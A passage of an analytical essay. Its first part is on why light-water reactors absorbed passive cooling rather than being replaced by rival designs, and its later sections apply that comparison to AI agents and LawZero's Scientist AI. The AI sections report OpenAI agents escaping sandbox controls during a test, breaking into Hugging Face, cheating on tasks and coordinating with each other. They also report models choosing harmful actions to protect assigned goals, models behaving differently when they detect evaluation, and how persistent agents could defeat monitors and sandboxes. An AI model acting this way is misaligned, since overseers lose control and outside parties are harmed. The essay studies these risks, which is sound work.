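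PIUS failed as a replacement for conventional light-water reactors, but the gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors may only be late. Both survived as engineering ideas, and China has built a modular gas-cooled plant, HTR-PM. If the American projects keep to their schedules, they will start about 45 years after Weinberg and colleagues published their case for a second nuclear era. For much of that time, neither type had an American sponsor willing to pay for a first plant, so their absence from the market is weak evidence about whether they would have worked.

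But the advocates of the 1980s wanted new reactors to replace light-water reactors, and that has not happened even where the technology survived. Natrium and the four Texas reactors would together produce about 665 MWe, or 60% of the output of one AP1000. China alone is building many times that capacity in light-water reactors. The new projects also aim at somewhat different customers, such as a factory that needs steam or a utility that wants to store heat. They could succeed commercially while most new nuclear electricity still comes from light-water reactors. Stronger evidence of replacement would be repeat orders from utilities that had seen the cost and performance of the first plants and could have bought an AP1000 instead.

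## Explanations of the outcome

The light-water industry absorbed passive cooling, in the sense that it adopted a feature that answered the main argument for rival reactors while keeping its own basic design. But "absorbed" also implies that the industry took the idea from its rivals, which is much harder to establish.

### Who influenced whom

| Year | Rival designs and their advocates | Light-water programmes |
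|---|---|---|
| 1979 | ASEA-Atom starts work on PIUS | – |
| 1981 | Weinberg's group begins its study | – |
| 1983 | Hannerz publishes his case for PIUS | EPRI starts its programme, mainly for a large plant with conventional cooling |
| 1984 | Weinberg's group publishes its results | – |
| 1985 | – | EPRI begins to study small, innovative plants |
| 1986 | General Electric's PRISM goes to the NRC for early review | The Department of Energy starts to support the work that becomes AP600 |
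| 1987 | Lidsky's article appears | – |
| 1989 | Oak Ridge reports on research into PIUS-type reactors | EPRI's managers report growing interest in passive plants |

EPRI turned to small, innovative plants a year after Weinberg's group published, so it may have been responding to that work, or the two groups may have reacted separately to Three Mile Island. Lidsky's article came too late to have prompted AP600.

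There is some evidence that the light-water industry and the advocates of rival reactors shared a motive. The National Research Council described the development of advanced reactors, including the passive light-water designs, as partly an attempt to respond to public demand for more safety. EPRI's managers also promoted simplicity and less reliance on operators, much as the rivals' advocates did.

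The Department of Energy also supported both camps. *Developmental Light-Water Reactor Program* (Forsberg, 1989) describes the department's small effort at Oak Ridge to develop reactors like PIUS, which ran while the department was supporting AP600 and SBWR. Oak Ridge staff catalogued 70 categories of passive and inherent safety technology, some already in commercial use. They also filed reports on a new passive system for removing decay heat, which they thought would suit both existing and future light-water reactors and would have prevented the core damage at Three Mile Island. Their work on alternative reactors therefore also produced technology for conventional ones, but by then Westinghouse and General Electric had already settled on the main cooling systems for their own designs.

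Those systems had older origins. Oyster Creek, a General Electric boiling water reactor that started up in New Jersey in 1969, had isolation condensers, and Humboldt Bay in California had circulated water through its core without pumps since 1963. Westinghouse's concept came from its small reactor for military bases. Taylor and colleagues called the passive plant a "back to basic design" and admitted that the industry had perhaps temporarily forgotten some early lessons.

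Utilities also had reasons independent of PIUS to want a smaller plant. Taylor and colleagues expected plants of 500 to 600 MWe to fit more easily into most utilities' plans for new capacity, and hoped they would be quicker to build.

Light-water engineers probably did not need the example of the rival inherently safe reactors to design gravity-driven cooling, but those reactors may have made utilities and the government more willing to pay for it. Taylor and colleagues instead credited the success of their own early design work, but they managed the programme and had an interest in saying so. Records of EPRI's discussions in 1984 and 1985 would be better evidence than anything either side published.

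### Why US utilities stopped ordering reactors

No US utility ever chose AP600 over PIUS, because US utilities bought neither kind of reactor for more than 30 years. Until the contracts for Vogtle and Summer in 2008, every order that led to construction dated from before 1974. Such orders stopped about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have been the original cause of the halt.

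The original cause was largely a forecasting error. According to the National Research Council, the industry forecast in 1974 that peak electricity demand would grow by 7.6% a year, doubling in ten years. Actual growth through 1983 was 2.9% a year, or about a third in a decade. Utilities had ordered an average of 31,000 MWe of nuclear capacity a year between 1970 and 1974, and they no longer needed much of it. Between 1972 and 1984 they spent more than $20 billion on 115 nuclear projects that they later cancelled.

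The plants they did finish became steadily more expensive. The National Research Council's figures below are in 1988 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Start of commercial operation | Number of plants | Cheapest | Average | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 13 | 480 | 817 | 1,234 |
| 1975–1976 | 12 | 562 | 1,035 | 1,284 |
| 1977–1980 | 11 | 562 | 1,118 | 1,608 |
| 1981–1984 | 15 | 1,003 | 1,733 | 3,326 |
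| 1985–1986 | 15 | 1,342 | 2,620 | 4,204 |
| 1987–1988 | 10 | 1,383 | 3,133 | 4,596 |

Average construction time rose from 5.4 years for plants that started operating before 1975 to 12.2 years for those that started operating in the late 1980s. The slowest took more than 19 years. Builders often began with less than 15% of the design complete, then had to change the design as the regulator issued new requirements.

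During the 1980s, the state commissions that set electricity prices refused to let some utilities charge customers for $13.8 billion of spending on nuclear construction, compared with $0.7 billion for all other plants. They disallowed about half of the nuclear total for alleged mismanagement, and $2.2 billion because customers did not need the capacity. Shareholders bore these losses, but if a reactor turned out to be cheap, regulated prices would pass much of the saving to customers. A utility's directors therefore had little reason to risk building any reactor, and even less reason to risk building an unfamiliar one.

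Slow construction had causes besides light-water technology. Reactors that joined the grid between 1978 and 1989 took an average of 11.1 years to build in the United States, including about two years of regulatory delay after Three Mile Island, but 5.9 years in France and 4.7 in Japan. Lidsky wrote in The New Republic that manufacturers, utilities and regulators worked closely together in France and Japan, and that the public had few chances to intervene. He thought the United States needed a reactor that suited its institutions because Americans wanted public participation and divided powers. The AP1000 partly tested this idea. It had far fewer parts than a conventional plant but still took ten years to build in Georgia.

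Cheap natural gas then kept new reactors out of the market. *The Nuclear Power Bargain* (Issues in Science and Technology, c. 2004) estimated that a reactor would have to cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, excluding interest, to compete with gas at the prices of most of the previous two decades. Adjusted for inflation, even the vendors' own estimates for the reactors in the 1992 comparison were all higher than that.

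Existing plants also reduced the need for new ones. According to the same article, US reactors increased their output after 1992 by the equivalent of 13 new 1,000 MWe plants. Owners were also extending the reactors' licences.

Weinberg had called for a second nuclear era with new reactors, but by 2003 he thought that small steps would dominate energy supply, at least in the short run. In *New Life for Nuclear Power* (Issues in Science and Technology), he wrote that well-maintained reactors might "never" wear out. Regulators had already extended 14 US licences, and a former NRC chairman expected essentially all 103 reactors to get at least 20 more years. That would add about 2,060 reactor-years, roughly the same as 51 new reactors each running for 40 years.

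An old reactor is hard to compete with because its owner has already paid for its construction. Weinberg cited an estimate that such a plant could produce electricity for less than two cents per kilowatt-hour. But most of this benefit goes to the generation after the one that pays for the reactor, so he did not expect the market alone to finance many new ones. He suggested that governments treat reactors as public infrastructure for limiting carbon dioxide emissions and support them with loan guarantees. He still expected inherently safe designs to continue developing, but his focus had shifted from arguing for a safer reactor to how new reactors of any kind would be financed.

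### Technological lock-in

Weak demand explains why US utilities bought no reactors, but not why countries that continued to buy them nearly always chose light water. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributed this choice to what economists call lock-in. If each use of a technology makes the next one cheaper or more reliable, an early lead can become permanent, even when a different technology would have been better with the same amount of experience.

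Cowan traced the light-water reactor's lead to the US Navy, which developed the reactor for submarines. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had learned the technology through this work, then sold power plants at fixed prices and absorbed any overruns. In 1963 General Electric promised that Oyster Creek would produce electricity for 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the government had estimated the year before.

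Cowan cites the economist Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%. Suppose both figures apply to two reactor types, and type B is inherently 5% cheaper than type A.

| Plants of the same type already built | Cost of the next type A | Cost of the next type B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 |
| One | 88 | 83.6 |
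| Two | 84.5 | 80.3 |

If the navy has already paid for two type A plants, the next customer can buy a third for 84.5 or the first type B for 95. That customer chooses A, and so do all later buyers. B would have to be more than 15% cheaper than A at the same stage of experience to win an order.

In this example, one subsidised type B plant would be enough to end the lock-in. It would cost 10.5 more than another type A, but the second type B would be slightly cheaper than A, and five type B plants would cost less in total than five more of type A. No single utility would pay the extra 10.5, because most of the savings would go to later buyers, but a government could if it knew that B was better.

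US light-water reactors became more expensive with experience, which weakens this account. Their average cost nearly quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, and the cost of even the cheapest plants nearly tripled. Stricter rules may have hidden some real learning, and statistical estimates try to separate the two effects. But utilities paid the actual price, so falling costs cannot explain why they stayed with light water in 1985. The National Research Council thought that competition among suppliers and the custom design of almost every plant had kept the industry from learning as it should have.

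Utilities relied on vendors' promises rather than operating experience when they placed the early orders. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 MW, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 MW.

A version of lock-in based on information fits the record better. In earlier work, Cowan had compared the choice to a slot machine with several arms, where the player can learn each arm's chances of paying out only by pulling it. A player with few pulls left may sensibly stay with a mediocre arm rather than try an unknown one. By 1990, US utilities had run about 110 light-water reactors and knew how projects went wrong. They knew much less about the gas-cooled reactor and almost nothing about how PIUS would behave in daily use.

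The experience of US utilities in the 1970s supports this explanation. Six utilities planned large gas-cooled reactors early in the decade, and all the projects collapsed within a few years. According to Cowan, three of the six also planned light-water plants, cancelled none of them, and had started building all of them by 1974. Falling demand alone should have hurt both types. The comparison is imperfect because the gas-cooled reactors' supplier was losing money on its contracts and wanted to leave the business.

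It is also unclear whether the better technology lost. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit if it had won, which nobody can observe for a technology that lost. In a 1954 survey that he cites, the estimated costs per kilowatt-hour were 0.64 cents for boiling water reactors, 0.65 for fast breeders and 1.03 for sodium-graphite reactors, but the survey's author warned that even the largest of these differences might be within the margin of error. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran more reliably than light-water reactors, but Britain's gas-cooled reactors of 1978 to 1989 took 12.8 years to build, longer than the American average. Cowan reports that the British reactors performed well after the mid-1980s.

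Engineers developed PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor and PRISM as far as they could with drawings, calculations and partial tests, but they had no one to pay for a first plant. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further than Cowan and overstates the case by arguing that dependence on the light-water reactor kept engineers from developing a safer one.

### Vendors protecting their investment

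Lidsky blamed the industry. Manufacturers had invested heavily in factories and proprietary designs, which would become worthless if a very different reactor replaced theirs. He thought pride mattered even more. The engineers who had brought nuclear power into use 25 years earlier now ran the companies, and they could not promote a much safer reactor without implying that their existing ones were not safe enough. He accused the Energy Department, the vendors and the utilities of actively impeding safer designs.

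Light-water vendors developed rival reactors and advertised better safety, contrary to what Lidsky's explanation implies. General Electric designed PRISM, and ASEA-Atom, which sold boiling water reactors, invented PIUS. By 1989 Westinghouse, General Electric and EPRI were promoting plants that would be safer than the existing ones. The Energy Department, which Lidsky included in the coalition, was paying for work on the gas-cooled reactor.

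Two cases suggest a weaker version of his argument, that a vendor will explore a replacement when somebody else pays or when its existing business is in trouble. General Electric developed PRISM largely with government money and did not build one with its own money when that funding ended. ASEA-Atom started PIUS when Swedish politics had closed its home market to new reactors, so it had less to lose than most vendors. Vendors did not need to suppress the rival designs, because declining to pay for a first plant had the same result. A company with no stake in light water might also have declined, given the lack of customers.

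Lidsky's point about pride is harder to test, because he offered his impression of the industry's leaders, and people who sincerely believed their reactors were safe enough would have behaved in much the same way.

### Buyers, rules and the first plant

The utilities' requirements explain which designs engineers finished much better than they explain which reactors were built. AP600 and SBWR, which received industry support, closely match the requirements, including in their original size and the absence of a prototype. But the utilities that wrote the requirements did not buy either plant.

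The NRC's rules also favoured familiar designs. According to the National Research Council, the 1989 licensing rule allowed the designer of an unfamiliar reactor to prove its safety either through analysis, tests and experience or by testing a full-size prototype. The first route would have been difficult for a design with no operating history.

However, the NRC's rules also slowed AP600, and PIUS found no buyer even in countries where the NRC had no authority. The rules made a first plant slower and more expensive, but they cannot have been the main obstacle everywhere.

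Both groups faced the cost and risk of building a first plant. Even the first AP1000s depended on Chinese state companies or US loan guarantees, and the rivals would probably have needed a prototype as well.

Governments had solved this problem once for light water. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran civilian and military nuclear work, accounted for about 20% of federal research spending in the early post-war years and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40% of the commission's share on average, or very roughly 8% and later 4% of federal research money. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study values that subsidy, through 2005, at no less than the commission's total spending on civilian power reactor research from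 1954 to 1972. The limit protected every type of reactor, however, so it did not favour light water over its rivals.

The commission supported other reactor types besides light water, so Lidsky exaggerated when he wrote that it had diverted all its available development money to light water. Two of the other reactors it supported, a sodium-cooled one at Hallam in Nebraska and one cooled by an organic liquid at Piqua in Ohio, shut down within about three years of starting. Light water won partly because it had more support and partly because some early competitors worked badly.

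By the 1980s nobody was offering the rivals support on the earlier scale. Weinberg's proposed $500 million prototype was never funded, and Forsberg's programme consisted mainly of exploratory work at laboratories and universities. Forsberg justified the programme by arguing that safety drove the cost of nuclear power, so a radically safer reactor should also be cheaper. But the government's own researchers had not yet checked this argument for funding a new reactor. Existing studies did not show how much of a plant's operating cost went to core cooling, security and other functions, and Forsberg planned a study to find out.

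Later events suggest that federal money mattered. In 2020 the Department of Energy agreed to pay up to half the cost of the first Natrium and Xe-100 plants, and both received construction permits in 2026. But by then expected electricity demand had also risen, and the NRC had become quicker at reviewing unfamiliar designs.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

France, Japan, South Korea and China kept building reactors after American orders stopped, and almost all of those reactors used light water. The collapse in US demand explains why neither AP600 nor its rivals found American buyers in the 1990s, but it cannot explain why other countries preferred light water. The most likely reason is prior experience, since many of these countries had started with American designs and trained their engineers on them.

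The evidence shows much less clearly how experience had this effect. It could have reduced costs or uncertainty, or shaped the regulations or what utilities asked for. All four effects would have grown stronger as more light-water reactors were built, and each would have led buyers to choose another light-water reactor. A country that paid for a first gas-cooled plant without changing its regulations would help to distinguish them. The United States changed its funding and its regulatory practice at about the same time, so Natrium and the Xe-100 will not clearly distinguish these effects.

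Light-water reactors may also have been at least as good as their rivals. Utilities would have ordered them whether the reason was merit or lock-in, so the orders alone cannot separate the two explanations. That would require the industry to gain comparable experience with a rival design and then compare costs. China's single modular gas-cooled plant provides some of that experience, but not enough to establish what a tenth plant would cost.

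Only two groups of American owners, at Vogtle and Summer, signed contracts for passive light-water reactors and began construction. They could not have bought a rival type instead, because none had a certified design. Even if rivals had been available and equally attractive, two independent buyers choosing at random between light water and another type would both have picked light water one time in four.

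One national case is enough to show that an industry can adopt passive cooling without changing its basic reactor, and that a technically credible alternative can go unbuilt for decades even if no one shows it to be unsafe. Estimating how often an incumbent survives by adding its rivals' best features would require many such contests, including ones the incumbent lost.

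## AI agents: added safeguards or a safer design?

AI agents are systems that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps, such as writing and running software. Their developers face a choice much like the one reactor vendors faced after Three Mile Island. They can keep the basic design and add safeguards, or build a different kind of system with no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create the methods behind today's AI, argues for the second option.

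Others have compared AI with nuclear technology for different purposes. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as nuclear and aviation companies already do. Bengio has compared the race to build AI with the failed attempt to put atomic weapons under international control in 1946. Neither comparison concerns the contest between reactor types, so any implication of that contest for AI agents is an inference from the two records.

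### A system without goals

Companies train the leading AI models in two stages, as Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The company then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores can be for correct answers, for completing tasks in the outside world or for behaviour that human raters approve of.

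Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody chose. Human writing is full of people protecting themselves and trying to gain control. Staying in operation and gaining resources also help with almost any task, so training for results can favour them. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for behaviour that training has made likely, without implying consciousness. He expects misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers train them differently.

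Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

It would have two components. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data and assign each one a probability. An inference machine would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, so its answers would be less certain when plausible theories made different predictions. If a doctor asked whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, the system would return the probability that it does, with reasons the doctor could check.

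Several restrictions should keep the system from developing goals by accident. It would train on a fixed set of data, and its score would not depend on what happened in the world after it answered. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could ask for a prediction on the assumption that nobody would see it, which removes the opportunity for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The world model would also favour short theories by halving a theory's starting probability for each extra bit in its description. A hidden agenda that took 10 extra bits to describe would therefore make a theory's starting probability 1,024 times lower. But fitting the data 1,024 times better would cancel this penalty. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda to make predictions worse, though they acknowledge that the problem needs more research.

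They proposed three uses for the system. Scientists could use it instead of an agent to suggest hypotheses and the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. Researchers could also use it, rather than rely on an agent's advice, to investigate whether anyone can safely build an agent far more intelligent than people. Only the first use replaces agents, and only for some kinds of work.

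The design would be easy to undo. If someone repeatedly asked Scientist AI what to do next to achieve a goal, followed its answer and reported the result, the two together would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted security measures and laws as well as a safer design.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main publication so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical safety case for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 5% to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

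The safety case depends mainly on two requirements. The first is that software must label the training data before the Predictor learns from it. A measurement or a proven theorem can be labeled a fact, but most other text is labeled only as a record that someone made a claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation for why the person made it. This should teach the Predictor to explain what people write rather than imitate it.

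The second requirement, consequence-invariance, is that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects.

Separate code would use these forecasts as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would compare the chance of harm if the agent goes ahead, p₁, with the chance if it does not, p₀, and block the action when

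$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where α is a limit that people have set in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patch raises the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 2%. The left side is then about 3.0, so a limit of 2 would block the patch and a limit of 4 would allow it. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

The paper's central result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

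$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\le C\times R$$

The paper groups all possible Predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

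The formula is simple algebra, so its accuracy depends on the values of R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper measures neither number. Core damage frequencies have a similar weakness, although reactor analysts at least had failure records for ordinary pumps and valves.

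The safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, inputs written to deceive the system, several Predictors that interact, or agents built around a Predictor. The paper gives requirements for the software that labels the data, but no finished method. In the reactor engineers' terms, the Predictor would be inherently safe against one hazard, its own hidden goals, while the guardrail around it is an added safety system.

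### From replacement to guardrail

LawZero started with about $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

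By late 2026 this money had produced theory and experiments but no product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview of the design and a study of existing language models. In the study, its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked the model to identify that sentence. All the models they tested could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy.

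Bengio's announcement of the organisation, *Introducing LawZero*, described its research plan as developing a trustworthy AI that is not an agent. LawZero still plans for the Predictor not to be an agent, but now expects to use it first to monitor other companies' agents. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the immediate goal is a tool that developers could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, said a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude would come "maybe at the end".

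This is a change of emphasis more than a retreat, because the 2025 paper already listed guardrails as a use of Scientist AI and proposed adapting existing language models for the purpose until the full system was ready. Still, the leading advocate of a different design is first developing a safety feature for the established one. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, whereas Lidsky would have regarded the equivalent outcome for reactors as a failure.

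LawZero is also researching how to extend the Predictor to agentic systems, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Separate code that people can inspect would supply the goals, and the Predictor would check the actions. The basic design would differ from that of present agents, but the published safety case does not cover it.

### What developers have added, and how it has held

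Agent developers already use defence in depth, with several layers of protection. They reward acceptable behaviour during training, run agents in isolated computer environments called sandboxes, and use other AI systems to monitor the agents' actions and written reasoning. The most serious test of this approach so far came in July 2026.

During an internal cybersecurity test that month, OpenAI agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May, but the company did not understand what had happened until about 20 July. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

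As with Three Mile Island, both sides can cite the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A defender of agents could therefore conclude that the usual safeguards might have prevented the break-in and that test environments need them too.

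But OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and similar cheating had become more common during the model's training, which then reinforced it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents continued even after they had the answers, because they expected a further check that the scoring system did not make. This fits Bengio's explanation that scores shape goals designers never intended. Developers may not have to abandon agents, though, since OpenAI might reduce the problem by scoring tasks differently or rewarding a model for giving up on an impossible one.

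OpenAI said it would apply stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, isolate its sandboxes further and use much more computing power for monitoring. It also delayed some training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She expected agents to be much more capable within six months and to look for new weaknesses if their motives had not changed.

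Outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of what they learned. Three days after the company disclosed its involvement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day, after its three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident.

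Experiments show weaknesses in two of the other layers. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models on 94 short fictional scenarios in which an assigned goal conflicted with avoiding harm. When the models had to choose between two labels, the probability of the harmful choice was 37.5%. It was higher when they described their next action in a sentence or issued it as a command to a software tool. Safety training may therefore look more effective in a question-and-answer test than it will when a model can act.

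The other study tested a safeguard similar to the one LawZero proposes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) used a separate model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Showing agents these predictions lowered the safety score, on a 100-point scale, by 3.4 points for one model and 1.9 for another, and raised it by 2.6 for a third. When the predictions constrained what the third model could do, its safety score rose by 5.8 points but its task-completion score fell by 4.7. Changing the prediction model did not remove this trade-off. None of the predictors was a Scientist AI, which should be more accurate and better at estimating its own uncertainty. But the results show that a guardrail can make an agent less useful, and that an agent may use a warning poorly.

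### Comparing the causes

US utilities wanted almost no new reactors of any type, which hurt both PIUS and AP600. Demand for AI is strong, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A growing market leaves more room for a newcomer, but customers want to buy work done by agents. PIUS would have supplied the same electricity as a light-water reactor, whereas a Scientist AI that only answers questions would be at a commercial disadvantage because someone else would still have to write the software, send the email or run the experiment.

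The cost of building a first example is an obstacle in both cases. The prototype that Weinberg wanted in 1984 would cost roughly $1.6 billion in today's money, and nobody paid for it. LawZero's government funding is a little over $200 million, about an eighth as much. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio writes that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more but lacks time and people. But two governments have already agreed to support the safer AI design, before either approach has won. The US government supported Natrium and the Xe-100 only decades after such reactors were first proposed.

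Utilities specified what they wanted in a new reactor, including that it need no prototype, which favoured familiar technology. AI developers largely set their own safety requirements. Insurers could come to fill the role that utilities had, because Patriquin reports that major insurance companies have balked at covering losses from AI. The US government limited reactor owners' liability for accidents, which reduced the financial reward for choosing a safer reactor. If AI companies and their customers had to bear their own losses, they would have more reason to pay for a system with a better safety case.

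Reactor vendors needed approval before anyone could build their designs, and AP600 spent more than seven years in review. The United States requires no comparable licence for AI agents. A company could release a Scientist AI without waiting for regulators to write new rules, an advantage that PIUS lacked. But without a licence requirement, no regulator can insist on evidence that a system has no hidden goals.

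A licence that applied only to released products would have missed the July incident, which began with an unreleased model inside a company. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European Union's AI regulators, and that US state laws may be less well suited to such events. In a later discussion of agent containment, LawAI called for mandatory reporting and more government visibility into how companies use AI internally.

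Agents are much easier to test than reactors. If a company runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The AP1000 fleet would need 3,000 reactor-years without a failure to establish the same limit per reactor-year. But the calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models, unlike reactors, can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

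Lidsky's licensing by test would be hard to apply to agents for another reason. It required staging the worst possible accident, and an agent with access to many tools has no obvious worst case. Investigating an accident is also difficult. In the OpenAI case, the METR investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They did not think it had deceived them but could not confirm this. METR has since asked for much deeper access after serious incidents, including permission to rerun the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

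AI developers can also change their designs much faster than reactor builders can. The light-water industry took 33 years to get from EPRI's first study of small passive plants to an operating AP1000, while OpenAI announced new safeguards about five weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face incident. This speed makes it easier for developers to adopt a rival's ideas. But because companies replace their AI models often, current designs lack one of the light-water reactor's main advantages, a fleet of paid-off plants that could run for decades. A better design could in principle take over within a few years. The remaining lock-in would come from what companies know about training current agents and from the software customers have built around those agents.

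### When the system works against its safeguards

An AI agent can look for a way around its safeguards if doing so helps it complete a task, whereas a reactor may overheat, leak or confuse its operators but does not try to bypass its emergency cooling. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the reactor case is a guide to AI.

The difference affects how much protection several barriers provide. Suppose that a monitor and a sandbox each miss one harmful action in 100, and that their failures are independent. Together they miss a fraction p of one in 10,000. If harmful actions are rare accidents, this is good protection. If an agent keeps trying, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

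$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 10,000. Many copies of an agent running at once could make that many attempts quickly. The real figure could be worse, because agents may learn from failures and share any weakness they find. Engineers can also learn from failed attempts and repair the barriers, but only if they notice them.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail would not fully solve this problem. A Predictor without goals would have no reason to help an agent hide something, which is an advantage over a monitor built from another agent. But the combined system would still contain an agent, which might look for actions the Predictor wrongly considers harmless. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more research was needed to know whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hid its goals. Like the AP1000, the combination would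 adopt a safety feature from a rival design but keep the hazard that design was meant to remove.

But AI developers might be able to use better training to prevent agents from developing goals that conflict with their safeguards. Reactor vendors had no comparable option, because every fission reactor produces decay heat. An agent trained well enough would not look for gaps in its safeguards, so ordinary barriers would deal mostly with accidents. The choice between absorption and replacement therefore depends heavily on whether developers can fix an agent's motives without giving up the training methods that make it useful.

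### The case for absorption

Customers pay for completed work, and agents can do that work now. Agent developers have the money, computers and staff to add safeguards after each incident, and they could buy or copy a good guardrail from LawZero. Investigators and policy researchers have mostly asked for minimum standards, incident reporting and more outside scrutiny, none of which would rule out agents. Even LawZero plans to enter the market by making other companies' agents safer.

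Partial success would be enough for absorption. The core of Westinghouse's reactor could still melt, but regulators and some buyers considered the design safe enough. If added safeguards kept serious accidents with AI agents rare, few customers would accept a less capable or more expensive system to remove the remaining risk. On this forecast, the leading products of the early 2030s would still be agents that developers trained by rewarding results, with a separate predictor checking their riskier actions.

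### The case for replacement

AI agents might get better at defeating their safeguards as they become more capable, so each new generation would need stronger safeguards than the last. Vendors of light-water reactors did not face this problem when they improved their safety systems. If AI developers cannot keep up, they will have to stop making agents more capable, accept worse accidents or change the basic design. Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI would instead become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. If experiments confirmed this, its advantage over agents would grow over time.

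A severe accident could also change what buyers and governments demand. In an article on Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot that might be the last. After a much worse incident, regulators might require evidence that a system has no hidden goals, and developers of ordinary agents might be unable to supply it. Because these developers have no 40-year plants to protect, they could switch to another design at the next round of training. The replacement could do more than answer questions. An agent built from a Predictor and inspectable code could do the same work as existing agents, and customers might hardly notice the change in basic design.

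Over the next few years, developers seem more likely to add safeguards to existing AI agents than to replace them with a safer design, mainly because no replacement is ready to buy. The longer-term outcome is much less certain. Light-water reactors show that an established design can survive by adding safety features, but the hazard those features guarded against stayed the same, while the hazards from AI agents may change.

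| What to observe | Favours absorption | Favours replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's first products, due in 2027 | Developers buy or copy them to monitor agents | Customers use them for work they previously gave to agents |
| How companies train their leading models | They keep rewarding models for results in the world | A major developer stops doing so |
| Serious incidents as agents improve | They become rarer for the same amount of use | They become worse despite added safeguards |
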